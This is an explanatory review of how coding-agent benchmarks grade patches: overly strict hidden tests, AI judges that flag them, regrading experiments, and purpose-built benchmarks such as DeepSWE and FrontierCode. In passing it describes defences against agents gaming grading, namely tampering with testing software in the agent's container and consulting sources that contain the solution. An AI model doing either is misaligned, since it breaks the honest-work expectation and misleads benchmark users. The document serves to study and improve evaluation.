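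### A question about competent developers

Aggarwal and Hu imagine several competent developers on the project who each write a correct fix after reading the task statement, without seeing the tests or the original fix. A test is overly strict if it would reject any of these fixes. A fix counts as correct only if it handles the reported case and closely related inputs, so a test isn't unfair for rejecting a patch that works only for the issue's own example.

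The answer is a score from 1 to 4, which the researchers call the Spec-Test Coverage Gap. The examples come from their instructions to the models.

| Score | What the tests require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the statement describes | The issue says that clearing a queue leaves items behind, and the test checks that the queue is empty |
| 2 | Also what a careful reader would infer | The issue says that 2.5 rounds to 2 instead of 3, and the test also checks −2.5 |
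| 3 | One acceptable result out of several | The issue asks for a clear error, and the test requires an exact message |
| 4 | Details of how the developers wrote the fix | The issue says that saving a name with an emoji crashes, and the test calls a private function and expects "?" |

The strictest check in a task determines its score. A score of 3 or 4 means some reasonable correct fix would fail, even if most developers would write one that passes.

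The two judges are Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each receives the task statement and the hidden tests, lists everything the tests require, and sorts the requirements into those the statement settles, those that convention or existing code settles, and those left open. For each open requirement, the judge describes a reasonable fix that would violate it or explains why there is none. The task gets the lower of the two scores, so both judges must give at least a 3 to flag it.

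Unlike OpenAI's raters in 2024, the judges don't see the reference fix. In a trial on 138 tasks, showing it to them made them agree more often but did not measurably change their accuracy.

### The date widget in django-16667

Django has a form element called `SelectDateWidget`, with separate menus for the year, month and day. If someone sends the server a request with an enormous number for one of these, Python cannot convert the number and the program crashes with an `OverflowError`. The issue is a request to fix this crash.

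It does not specify what the widget should return instead. The hidden test requires the exact text `"0-0-0"`. A developer could reasonably make the widget return the values the user submitted, as it already does for other invalid dates. That fix stops the crash and follows the existing code, but it fails the test.

The example also shows a limit of the method. The best argument for the alternative fix is the widget's existing behaviour, but the judges see only the parts of the project's code that appear in or around the changed tests. In other tasks, existing code might determine a detail that the statement seems to leave open, and the judges would then flag a fair test as too strict.

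### Checking the judges against known cases

Aggarwal and Hu needed tasks whose tests were already known to be either too strict or sound. They took the strict examples from two human audits. Some are SWE-bench tasks with clear issues that OpenAI left out of SWE-bench Verified because all three raters thought the tests might reject valid solutions. The others are tasks that a separate project had repaired because their tests were too narrow. The sound examples come from SWE-bench Verified. All three raters had approved their tests, and at least 90% of the top 30 submissions had solved them, with patches that differed from one another.

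The researchers developed their instructions on 138 of these tasks, then ran the judges once on the other 206.

| Tasks | Number | Flagged by both judges |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, from SWE-bench | 67 | 65 (97%) |
| Strict, from SWE-Bench Pro | 45 | 35 (78%) |
| All strict tasks | 112 | 100 (89%) |
| Sound tasks | 94 | 4 (4%) |

The judges missed more cases in SWE-Bench Pro. Its problem statements are long and already specify many names and messages, so a single missing detail is easier to overlook.

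Claude Opus 5.5 alone did exactly as well as the two judges together. GPT-6.1 Sol alone did worse, wrongly flagging 18% of the sound tasks.

The four flags on sound tasks may be correct. The tests for these tasks require details that the statements leave open, such as a fixed order for a list or an exact error message. The alternatives aren't wrong just because nearly every agent made the expected choice. A more serious limitation is that both groups contain clear cases, so the results are weak evidence of how the judges handle borderline ones.

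### How many tasks the judges flagged

The judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, of which 39 received a score of 4, and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, of which 115 received a score of 4.

The formula for correcting an imperfect test also applies to these counts. If the judges catch 89% of strict tasks and wrongly flag 4% of sound ones, the corrected share of strict tasks in SWE-bench Verified is 22.5%, almost the same as the raw figure. For SWE-Bench Pro, where the judges caught only 78% of strict tasks, the same false-flag rate would give 42%. But nobody has measured the false-flag rate on SWE-Bench Pro. If it were 15%, the corrected share would be 32%.

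The top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. Difficulty explains part of this gap. The judges flagged 13% of the tasks that OpenAI's raters expected to take under 15 minutes and 58% of those expected to take more than an hour. Even among the under-15-minute tasks, the submissions solved 41% of the flagged ones and 93% of the rest.

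Strict tests would produce this pattern, but so would judges that respond to some other feature of hard tasks. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers had to check whether the rejected patches failed because of the requirements the judges had identified.

### Loosening the tests and regrading old patches

They collected 2,186 failed patches from the top 30 submissions, covering 108 of the 117 flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Each patch had failed at least one fail-to-pass test without breaking any pass-to-pass test. Claude Opus 5.5 then edited the tests to remove only the requirements that the statement left open. It saw the reference fix and the judges' explanations, but none of the agents' patches. A loosened version had to meet three conditions:

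1. At least one fail-to-pass test still fails on the old code.
2. The reference fix passes every test.
3. Patches that passed the original tests still pass.

The model produced valid new tests for 93 tasks. It wrote none for the other 15 because it classified the original tests as matching the statement. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the new tests, counting all patches for those 15 tasks as failures.

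One flagged task comes from Pylint, the Python code checker. The issue is a request for Pylint to stop storing data in `~/.pylint.d` and follow a standard that, according to the issue, puts such data under `~/.local/share/`. The original test requires the user's cache directory instead. All 30 submissions failed it but passed the loosened test. One of them had used `~/.local/share/pylint`, as described in the issue.

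However, the loosened test accepts almost any full path that contains the name Pylint. A patch that stored the data in `/tmp/pylint` would pass, although nothing in the issue supports that choice. The three conditions cannot prevent this because they ensure only that a new test still detects the original bug and accepts patches that were already passing.

### Why the forced control matters

Loosening a test lets more patches through whether or not the original was unfair, so the 61% needs a comparison. Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen one test requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged. Of the 417 patches that had previously failed these tasks, 29% then passed.

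The 32-point gap is good evidence that the flags identify something real, though its size is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 14 to 50 points). The control also shows how loosening tests can go wrong. Five tasks supplied 96 of its 120 newly passing patches, while only 8% of patches passed on the other 74 tasks. The researchers inspected a few patches from each of the five tasks. In four tasks, these patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed requirement had covered.

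In another comparison, the model received the same instructions for flagged and control tasks, without the judges' explanations, and could decline to change anything. It declined for all 79 control tasks, while 49% of the patches on flagged tasks passed. However, the model was also one of the two judges, so this result partly reflects its earlier judgments. The forced control is more informative because the model had to change the unflagged tests too.

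If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the 30 submissions would solve 33 to 60 more tasks, raising its score by up to 12 percentage points. TRAE with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code would move from third place to first on the leaderboard, and a simple scaffold with GPT-5.2 would rise from 23rd to 14th.

These gains are an upper bound on how much the flagged tests lowered scores by rejecting correct patches. A patch that passes a loosened test may still be wrong in the part that the test no longer checks, as some were in the control, and the researchers inspected only a few examples. The bound doesn't cover the whole benchmark, because the experiment left out 87 tasks that only one judge had flagged, and some of their tests may also have rejected correct patches.

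### Writing and running an alternative fix

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 Python tasks used to train agents. They used a stricter standard of evidence and counted a fault only when the tests had rejected an actual alternative fix.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol first rated every check in the fail-to-pass tests. If either model thought a check might reject a correct patch, both models, working as coding agents, wrote fixes that followed the statement but differed from the reference fix in the suspicious detail. They then ran the tests on these fixes. The models also reviewed each other's fixes and debated the result on 374 tasks, mostly because they had disagreed or been unsure when rating the checks. This extra step cleared 171 of those tasks.

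The two models judged the checks for 2,001 tasks, and 1,091 of these tasks (55%) had a test that rejected an alternative fix. Both models confirmed the verdict for 963 of the 1,091, and only one did for the other 128. In about half of the 1,091, the tests required behaviour that the issue had not requested.

Running the tests on a fix can prove that they reject it, but not that the fix is correct. A model still has to decide whether the fix is a reasonable reading of the issue, and often the same model wrote the fix. Two of the researchers checked a sample without knowing the models' verdicts. Both judged that the issue statement and the code left the tested detail open in 33 of 45 flagged checks. Of 30 checks that the models had cleared, one researcher said this of three and the other of one. The audit therefore appears to miss few overly strict checks, but some of its verdicts are open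 to dispute.

Repairing the task statements provides separate evidence. One task comes from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. According to the issue, removing a permission that doesn't exist should raise a certain error, but the test also requires the message "No policy is associated with the given resource.", which the issue does not mention. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved the task in none of eight attempts. After the researchers added the message to the statement, it succeeded in seven of eight.

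On 154 repaired tasks, the model succeeded on an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts per task, while its results on 92 unchanged tasks stayed the same. Some of that gain may come from hints in the repairs. In one task, the repair had to name the function that the test calls, which also showed the model where to make the change.

The 55% for SWE-Gym is much higher than the 23% for SWE-bench Verified, but people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for unfair tests, which nobody had done for SWE-Gym when it was assembled.

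### What models learn from faulty tasks

Zhang and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on the tasks. During training, the model attempts a task eight times and learns from the differences between attempts that earn a reward and those that don't. If all eight fail, it learns almost nothing from that task.

Developers often discard tasks that a model never solves, assuming they are too hard. In a sample of 512 original tasks, 74% of the never-solved ones had a strict test that the researchers could not repair, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. Discarding the never-solved tasks therefore removes many faulty ones, but these did little harm. They made up 11.1% of the groups of eight attempts and only 0.9% of the groups the model learned from. Faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved made up 19.5% of the groups it learned from.

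One of these tasks asks for a warning in pandas, a library for data analysis. All eight attempts in one group added it. Only two passed and were rewarded, because in those the model had guessed the developers' sentence. Four of the others failed solely because their wording differed.

The researchers compared three sets of 512 training tasks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded on tasks outside the training data, averaged over three training runs.

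| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 397 tasks | SWE-Bench Pro V2, 638 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Training on the audited tasks improved scores on the two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points more than training on the original tasks, even though the two sets were equally difficult for the untrained model. This advantage is small, and individual runs overlap on each benchmark, but when averaged over both benchmarks, every run on audited tasks gained more than every run on original tasks. Part of the advantage may come from replacing unsolvable tasks with hard but solvable ones. The experiment cannot separate this from the benefit of removing misleading rewards, and it covers only one small model.

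Zhang and colleagues also added tests to catch wrong patches. About a quarter of the passing patches in their audited set were wrong. The added tests did not detectably change the scores, but the benchmarks' own tests also accept wrong patches, so the scores could not have shown whether the model was writing fewer of them.

### Other automatic auditors

SPICE, the earlier labelling tool from Oliva and colleagues, imitates the ratings that OpenAI collected in 2024. It labels each task three times, takes the majority verdict, and costs about $5 per thousand tasks. On 110 tasks, it matched the human majority on 87.3% of the issues but only 68.5% of the tests. When people reviewed 48 of its verdicts, they agreed with 60% of those about tests. SPICE also has the same weakness as OpenAI's scale, which gives tests that are too narrow and tests that are too broad the same bad rating, so a poor score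 doesn't show whether the tests reject correct patches or accept wrong ones.

ExLabel, a newer tool from *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, learns general rules from past human ratings and looks up the relevant ones for each new task. It wrongly flags about 15% of the tasks whose tests are adequate.

Wang, Xu and He (2026) developed PAIChecker to look for mismatches between an issue and its linked pull request. To develop it, they read all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found mismatches in 68 (13.6%). Many of these don't involve overly strict tests, and the largest group consists of defective pull requests that needed a later correction. They listed only one task, from Astropy, for requiring exact wording that the issue didn't give, because they define that fault narrowly and have other categories for extra features and incomplete issues. The mismatch rate in SWE-Gym was 44.3%. PAIChecker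 identified whether a task had a mismatch with up to 92% accuracy.

The human labels behind that figure overlap with the SWE-Gym audit. Zhang and colleagues found a strict test in 82% of the tasks that PAIChecker's annotators had marked as going beyond the issue, and in 37% of the others. The two methods detect related faults, but a person comparing an issue with a pull request misses many cases that they would find by examining each check.

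High detection rates can also be misleading, because an auditor may flag a faulty task for the wrong reason. Park (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?*, built Task Verification Bench from faults that benchmark makers had acknowledged and corrected. Counting every flag on a faulty task as a success overstated detection by up to 54 percentage points. When a flag counted only if it named the right fault, GPT-5.4 detected between 35% and 60% of the faults. GPT-5.4 could do worse with access to the grading program, because it then tended to attribute failures caused by the benchmark to its own code.

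Aggarwal and Hu's 89% figure has this weakness, because they counted flags without checking that the judges and the human auditors had found the same fault. The problem is less likely with a tool that looks for only one kind of fault. The regrading experiment also reduces the concern, because on 86 of the 93 tasks with loosened tests, at least one failed patch passed once the suspicious requirement was removed.

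### Reconciling the estimates with METR's check

The estimates of false rejections on SWE-bench Verified range from under 4% to more than 60%, largely because they are shares of different things.

| What the share describes | Share |
|---|---|
| Often-failed tasks with faults, in OpenAI's hand audit | 59.4% of 138 |
| All tasks flagged as overly strict by both judges | 23% of 500 |
| Failed patches on flagged tasks that pass loosened tests | 61% of 2,186 |
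| All failed patches by the top 30 submissions that pass loosened tests | 35% of 3,838 |
| Issues with a failed patch that maintainers would merge | 3.7% of 27 |

The regrading results give a rough value for r, the share of correct patches that the tests reject, which none of these figures measures directly. The top 30 submissions passed 11,162 times. If all those patches were correct, and so were the 1,331 that passed only the loosened tests, the original tests rejected 1,331 of 12,493 correct patches, or about 11%. This is lower than the share of flagged tasks because agents often pass a strict test anyway, and because some of the patches that fail are wrong.

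An r of 11% is compatible with METR's result. The five models in its study passed the tests on about 56% of tasks. If the tests rejected 11% of correct patches, the models would have written correct patches for about 63% of tasks, and the tests would have rejected correct patches on about 7%. Roughly 15% of the failed patches would then be correct. But a patch needs more than correctness to be merged. If the maintainers merged these correct patches at the same rate as patches that passed, they would merge about 6% of all failed patches, which is one or two of 27, and they actually merged one.

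METR's sample is too small to confirm the 11%, since we would also expect about one such issue if r were 5%. METR's low figure probably isn't due to its choice of projects, because Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 22 of the 95 tasks from the three projects METR studied, the same share as in the whole benchmark.

The rate also depends on the agent. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks, so the same tests rejected at most 15 of its correct patches.

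## Benchmarks with grading written for the purpose

Audits and repairs start with tests that developers wrote to confirm one fix. Benchmark makers can instead keep the real project and write new grading, deciding in advance which solutions should pass. Datacurve did this for DeepSWE in May 2026, and Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, did it for FrontierCode in June. Two papers from November 2026 reuse more of the original material. Longtail-SWE keeps real issues but rewrites their tests, and SWE-sweep keeps developers' tests except those that seem too strict.

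### How engineers write DeepSWE's tasks

DeepSWE has 113 tasks in 91 open-source projects. Shi says that software engineers write the tasks on a platform where they compete, and that many of them maintain or contribute to the projects they write tasks for. The engineers invent the changes instead of taking them from old pull requests, so an agent has no published fix to remember or look up.

Each task's author describes the change, writes a reference solution and writes hidden tests. The tests are meant to check only behaviour that a user of the code could observe. Shi's talk illustrates this with `runHook`, a function that runs code supplied by the caller. That code may finish at once or have to wait for something. A fair test tries both kinds and checks that the supplied code has run by the time `runHook` finishes. It doesn't call private helper functions, so an agent can organise its solution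 as it likes. The project's existing tests must also still pass.

The median DeepSWE task has 38 new tests, according to *The DeepSWE Scenario Catalog*, an outsider's guide to the tasks by entrpi. The median SWE-bench task has one fail-to-pass test. But DeepSWE's tests have more to cover, because its reference solutions add an average of 668 lines, about five and a half times as many as SWE-Bench Pro's. VentureBeat reported at the launch that DeepSWE's task statements are less than half as long as SWE-Bench Pro's. Datacurve wanted them to read like a request to a colleague, who would work out the details from the code. Shi concedes that some statements still hint at a method, because agents might otherwise make no progress.

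The catalog also shows that 106 of the 113 tasks request new features and only four are bug fixes. A DeepSWE score is therefore mainly evidence of how well an agent builds features, and provides little evidence of how well it fixes bugs.

### Four reference solutions that failed their own tests

Within a week of the launch, Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, ran every reference solution through the tests for its task. This took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar, because it needed no AI model. Four of the 113 solutions failed, and failed again when Kim ran them alone.

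All 113 solutions had failed in Kim's first run because Kim's machine was missing a software component, so Kim discarded that result. Kim kept the four later failures but couldn't tell whether they came from broken tasks, flaky tests, or changes in outside software since Datacurve built the containers.

Kim also questioned Datacurve's claim that its simple scaffold, mini-swe-agent, puts no model at a disadvantage. The supporting experiment compared it with the model developers' own scaffolds on ten tasks, with one run per combination. Ten tasks are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. Kim found no problem with the one task checked for originality, which did not match any code, issue or pull request in the project it came from.

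Datacurve released version 1.1 in June. According to the release notes (DeepSWE, 2026), the company removed flaky tests and fixed problems caused by changes in outside software. These problems were two of the three causes Kim had suggested, so the repairs may have resolved some or all of the four failures.

The new version also copies the agent's committed changes into a fresh container and runs the tests there, so an agent can no longer pass by tampering with the testing software in its own container. A report lists each test by name, which exposes tests that did not run. Datacurve also removed any later project history from the agent's container. Agents are unlikely to have copied solutions in the first version, because Datacurve searched the original projects for changes similar to its tasks and found none.

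Datacurve ran ten combinations of model and reasoning setting on both versions, and eight of the scores changed by less than four points. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed the most, rising from 28% to 37%. The leading models stayed in the same order, so the faults in the first version had little effect on how they compared.

### Wrong patches that pass DeepSWE's tests

Datacurve used a model to judge patches and found that only 0.3% of runs passed DeepSWE's tests with a wrong patch. Two later audits suggest that the true rate is much higher.

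Yao and colleagues applied TestJack, the audit they had also used on SWE-Bench Pro, to 6,236 attempts at DeepSWE tasks. Of the 2,848 attempts that had passed the tests, the AI auditor overturned 1,240 (43.5%), which lowered the resolve rate from 45.7% to 25.8%. That is a larger share than on SWE-Bench Pro (29.2%) or SWE-bench Verified (7.6%), so careful authorship did not keep weak tests out of DeepSWE.

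The 1,240 patches are 20% of all attempts, compared with Datacurve's 0.3%. If every patch that failed the original tests was wrong, those tests accepted about 27% of all wrong patches. Datacurve's judge assessed each patch by reading it, whereas TestJack's auditor wrote and ran tests. An error in a small part of a 600-line feature is easy to miss by reading alone.

TestJack's figure is uncertain too. Yao and colleagues also tried a procedure limited to three rounds of auditing per task on the same attempts. It overturned 1,822 passes, but only about 900 of these were among the 1,240 that the other procedure overturned. They attribute the disagreement mainly to task statements that leave requirements open. The short statements that make DeepSWE realistic thus also make it harder to tell whether a patch is wrong. Still, both procedures rejected 32% of passes.

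The second audit depends less on anyone's reading of the statement. In the Veritas paper, Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changed lines from reference solutions and graded the result. In 36 of 106 tasks, a solution with a missing block still received full marks. Some of these blocks may have contained only comments or optional tidying, so full marks don't always prove that the tests were weak. But the simplest explanation for most of the 36 is that the tests never exercised part of the feature.

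Neither result contradicts Datacurve's claim that DeepSWE rarely rejects correct patches. Testing only observable behaviour helps avoid false rejections, but it does not make the tests complete. From SWE-Bench Pro to DeepSWE, the range of models' scores at launch widened from 30 points to about 70, and Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 39% to zero. This wider spread does not show that the tests are complete, because harder tasks would produce it even with imperfect tests.

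Scores have continued to rise. When version 1.1 of DeepSWE came out, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, scored 70%. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* page lists 79.0% for Meta's Muse Wonder Full in October 2026.

### How FrontierCode grades a patch

Cognition set out to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's patch, a question METR had asked maintainers directly. The company's *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 projects. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Some tasks combine several past pull requests, and others began as free-form requests.

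For each task, a maintainer writes a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. Several kinds of check determine whether a patch meets them.

| What the criterion covers | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | It runs hidden tests, which a model may first adapt to the agent's code |
| Existing behaviour, build and formatting | It runs the project's own commands, which must succeed |
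| The agent's own tests | It runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Scope | It checks which files changed and by how much, sometimes with a model's help |
| Code quality | A model reviews the patch against written instructions |

Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a patch that failed any of them. A patch passes if it meets every blocker, and its score is then the share of the whole rubric, by weight, that it satisfies. A patch that fails a blocker scores zero, even if it satisfies 95% of the rubric by weight. The average score is lower than the pass rate whenever some passing patches fail criteria that aren't blockers.

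FrontierCode's grading includes a tool called mutagent, which uses a language model to edit the tests to match the agent's code where the task statement leaves names or wording open. In the attrs task, for example, it would replace `to_bool` with the agent's `to_boolean`. The edited tests then run as usual, so the result comes from running the code rather than from the language model's judgment.

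This is a promising way to reduce false rejections, but it makes the result depend on what the model changes. If an error message leaves out information that the user needs, rather than just differing in wording from the expected one, adapting the test to accept it hides a real fault. The tool can also edit the application's code, so it might repair the agent's mistake. Cognition's announcement does not report how often either happens.

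The check on the agent's own tests has a weakness that SWE-Factory also found in developers' tests. A test can fail on the old code merely because it calls a function that does not exist yet.

### A blocker that behaviour cannot explain

Cognition's worked example comes from a C++ project called jsonschema. The agent has to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, the channel programs use for diagnostics. It must then use the function for every warning in the code.

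When a warning runs over several lines, the maintainer wants a single call to `LOG_WARNING()` followed by all the lines. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to standard error. The user sees the same text either way, but the patch fails a blocker and scores zero.

The maintainer has a good reason for this preference. If someone later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. But the task statement does not mention this possibility. The blocker would be too strict as a test of whether the agent delivered the requested behaviour, though it may be accurate as a prediction of what this maintainer would merge.

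Another maintainer might accept a patch that the first one refused. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had merged, and many of the rejected patches were nearly ready. Giving a patch a zero for one objection magnifies such differences in judgement. FrontierCode's announcement does not include a comparable test with human patches or figures on how often a second maintainer agreed with the blockers.

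Cognition tested its rubrics in other ways. Each author tried to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then wrote a correct alternative to see whether the rubric would reject it. Devin looked for further ways to cheat. The author also wrote four solutions of varying quality to check that their scores were in the right order. A more experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher reviewed every task, and researchers solved a random subset themselves. Cognition thus checked for both kinds of error, which OpenAI's screening in 2024 did not do. Its deliberate search for wrong solutions that pass was also more thorough than anything in the repair of SWE-Bench Pro.

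### The 81% claim and the current scores

Lu and colleagues use the same number for two different claims. They first say in the announcement that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro. They later say that it produces 81% fewer misclassifications, counting both false acceptances and false rejections, than "other leading benchmarks". They say that the figure comes from an analysis of agents' attempts, but they don't say how many attempts Cognition analysed, or whether people or models decided which patches were correct.

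The two claims imply different error rates. If Datacurve's figures for SWE-Bench Pro were the starting point, an 81% reduction in false acceptances would bring them from 8.5% of runs to 1.6%, while the same reduction in all wrong verdicts would bring those from 32.5% to 6.2%. The DeepSWE audits also show that a more determined search can produce a result far from the benchmark maker's estimate. Cognition's claim is plausible given the work the company put in, but it is weak evidence of the actual error rate.

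At the launch, Claude Opus 4.8 led on all three of the benchmark's nested sets.

| Set | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond, the hardest | 50 | 13.4% | 3.8% |
| Main, including Diamond | 100 | 34.3% | 16% |
| Extended, all tasks | 150 | 51.8% | 37% |

The low Diamond score depends heavily on which tasks Cognition put in that set. The sets' averages imply that Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 55% on the next-hardest 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. These figures are approximate because Cognition reports each model at its best reasoning setting, which can differ between sets.

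Version 1.1 added a rule that agents may use the internet for ordinary research, but a run scores zero if the agent consulted a source that contained the solution. The top version 1.1 score that LLM Reference lists for the Main set is 54.6, which Claude Opus 5.5 reached in October 2026. Cognition's own leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page. Scores from different versions are not directly comparable, because a change in grading can affect them as much as a better model can.

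### Longtail-SWE: the same patches under repaired tests

Writing tasks from scratch loses the record of what users needed. Dobrovolskii and colleagues kept that record in Longtail-SWE by starting from real issues in 13 less common programming languages. They had AI models repair the tests and add clarifications to the problem statements, whereas the repair of SWE-Bench Pro left the tests fixed and changed mainly the statements.

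In 63 of the 202 final tasks, the statement did not change during the repair, so the researchers could compare the old and new tests directly by grading the same patches with both. Claude Opus 5.5 had made three attempts at each task.

| Tests | Patches that passed | Tasks solved in all three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 29.1% | 20.6% |
| After repair | 67.2% | 54.0% |

Of the 189 patches, 55 passed the old tests and 127 passed the new ones. At least 72 of the 134 failures therefore became passes without any change to the agent's code. The pass rate also rose for patches by a smaller model, Qwen 3.8 27B, from 15.2% to 31.0%.

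The tests clearly determined much of the score, but the comparison does not prove that all 72 patches were correct. Loosening a fair test also lets some failed patches pass, and 29% did in Aggarwal and Hu's control experiment. The 54% here is well above that, though the tasks and patches differ. The result would not apply to an average task, because the researchers deliberately included tasks whose tests seemed too narrow. To find remaining faults, they also used stored attempts by eight of the nine systems they evaluated, so the final tests may suit those systems' solutions particularly well.

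Judging whether a task is faulty is difficult. In a human check, two engineers independently examined 65 tasks from various stages of the process. One marked 44 as faulty and the other 41, and they agreed on only 40 of the 65. Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 means agreement at the level of chance and 1 means perfect agreement. After discussion, they settled on 51 faulty tasks and 14 sound ones. Most of the disagreements arose because one engineer noticed a fault that the other had missed.

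The three AI judges flagged 49 of the 51 faulty tasks, but also 7 of the 14 sound ones. This is a reasonable balance for a repair process, since an unnecessary repair mostly wastes computing time, but it makes the judges poor at estimating how common faults are. One judge flagged 328 of 364 tasks built by an earlier, fully automatic process, and that 90% is probably somewhat too high. The researchers acknowledge that the human check does not give an error rate for the 202 released tasks either.

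The main benefit of repair is that it keeps more tasks. The earlier method of discarding anything doubtful would have left 68 tasks from the same pool of candidates, instead of 202. Discarding also tends to favour small, simple changes.

### SWE-sweep: would any reasonable fix pass?

For *SWE-sweep*, Lieret, Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 4,068 bugs from 100 projects and looked for a past version of each project that contained as many of its known bugs as possible. An agent receives a whole project and has to find and fix its bugs without any issue to guide it. The best system, GPT-5.6 Sol, fixed 4.7% of the bugs.

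The hidden tests come from the developers' pull requests, so they could be too strict, as in other benchmarks. Not giving the agent an issue makes this worse, because the agent can't satisfy a requirement it has no way to discover. Lieret and colleagues therefore kept a bug only if three AI models agreed that the project's code and documentation showed what the right behaviour was, and that the tests did not demand incidental details.

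Four of the researchers then reviewed a random sample of 50 bugs from the final benchmark, judging among other things whether any reasonable fix would pass the tests. At least three of the four accepted every bug on this criterion. Even if the raters judged perfectly, finding no overly strict tests in a sample of 50 would be consistent with up to about 7% of the benchmark's bugs having tests that reject a reasonable fix.

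There are reasons to doubt that they would have noticed every strict test:

- Each reviewer spent between 0.9 and 2.5 hours on all 50 bugs, or one to three minutes per bug. OpenAI's raters in 2024 took about 27 minutes per rating.
- They saw the reference fix, as OpenAI's raters had.
- Rejecting a bug required a written explanation, while accepting it did not.
- They reviewed only bugs that the models had already approved, so the study does not show whether they would have rejected bad ones.

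In a stricter check, an AI model found that the project directly supported everything the tests required in 87.6% of cases. The rest may include expectations that a sensible developer would infer anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 75.3% of 684 bugs from 20 of the projects when it received the issue texts, and 87.3% when it was also told which lines to change and worked on one bug at a time. At most 13% of these bugs can therefore have tests that are impossible to pass, although a test that an agent passes may still reject other correct fixes.

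These results also show that strict tests do not explain the 4.7% score. Most of the difficulty lies in finding the bugs.

None of the review criteria addressed whether a wrong fix could pass the tests. SWE-sweep averages 1.6 fail-to-pass tests per bug, so it probably has the same weakness here as SWE-bench, though agents must also keep each project's full existing test suite working. The researchers kept fewer than half of the 9,057 bugs they could reproduce, favouring those whose correct fix is clear from the code. The benchmark therefore also underrepresents the many bugs in real projects whose solution depends on what the maintainers want.

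### Cost, size and outside inspection

The four benchmarks give up different things in exchange for fairer grading.

| Benchmark | Size | Source of the work | Source of the grading | Public tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 tasks | Changes that engineers invent | Engineers' new tests | Yes |
| FrontierCode | 150 tasks | Maintainers' past changes and requests | Maintainers' tests and rubrics, partly applied by models | No |
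| Longtail-SWE | 202 tasks | Real issues | Developers' tests, revised by models | Yes |
| SWE-sweep | 4,068 bugs | Real bugs, without the issues | Developers' tests, filtered by models | Yes |

At 40 hours per task, FrontierCode took at least 6,000 hours of skilled work. The engineers who ruled on the flagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 hours. The amount of work involved keeps purpose-written benchmarks small, and small benchmarks give imprecise scores. If DeepSWE's 113 tasks are a random sample of possible tasks, a score of 67% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The margins on DeepSWE's leaderboard are narrower because, according to Epoch AI, they reflect only the variation between repeated runs. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, but a lead of two or three points is still weak evidence that one model is better.

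Using models as judges lowers the cost and lets grading cover qualities that tests cannot measure. It also adds the judges' errors to the score, and these could favour some models over others, such as when a judge gives higher scores to code written in its own style. FrontierCode limits this risk by checking behaviour with ordinary tests wherever it can. Longtail-SWE limits it by using models only to build the benchmark, so anyone can run the final tests and get the same verdict.

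Both companies also have a commercial interest in the results. Datacurve sells training data, so it benefits if customers believe that existing tasks are poor and that its engineers write better ones. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and lists it among the scaffolds on its own leaderboard. Epoch AI publishes scores for both benchmarks but takes them from the companies instead of running the tests itself. It labels FrontierCode 1.1 "Not enough info" and SWE-bench Verified "Flawed".

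Outsiders found the faults in DeepSWE because Datacurve had published its tasks, tests and reference solutions. Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private so that models do not memorise them from training data, but this also prevents the same kind of audit. An evaluator with confidential access could rerun the 81% comparison and have other maintainers review a sample of the patches that failed a blocker.
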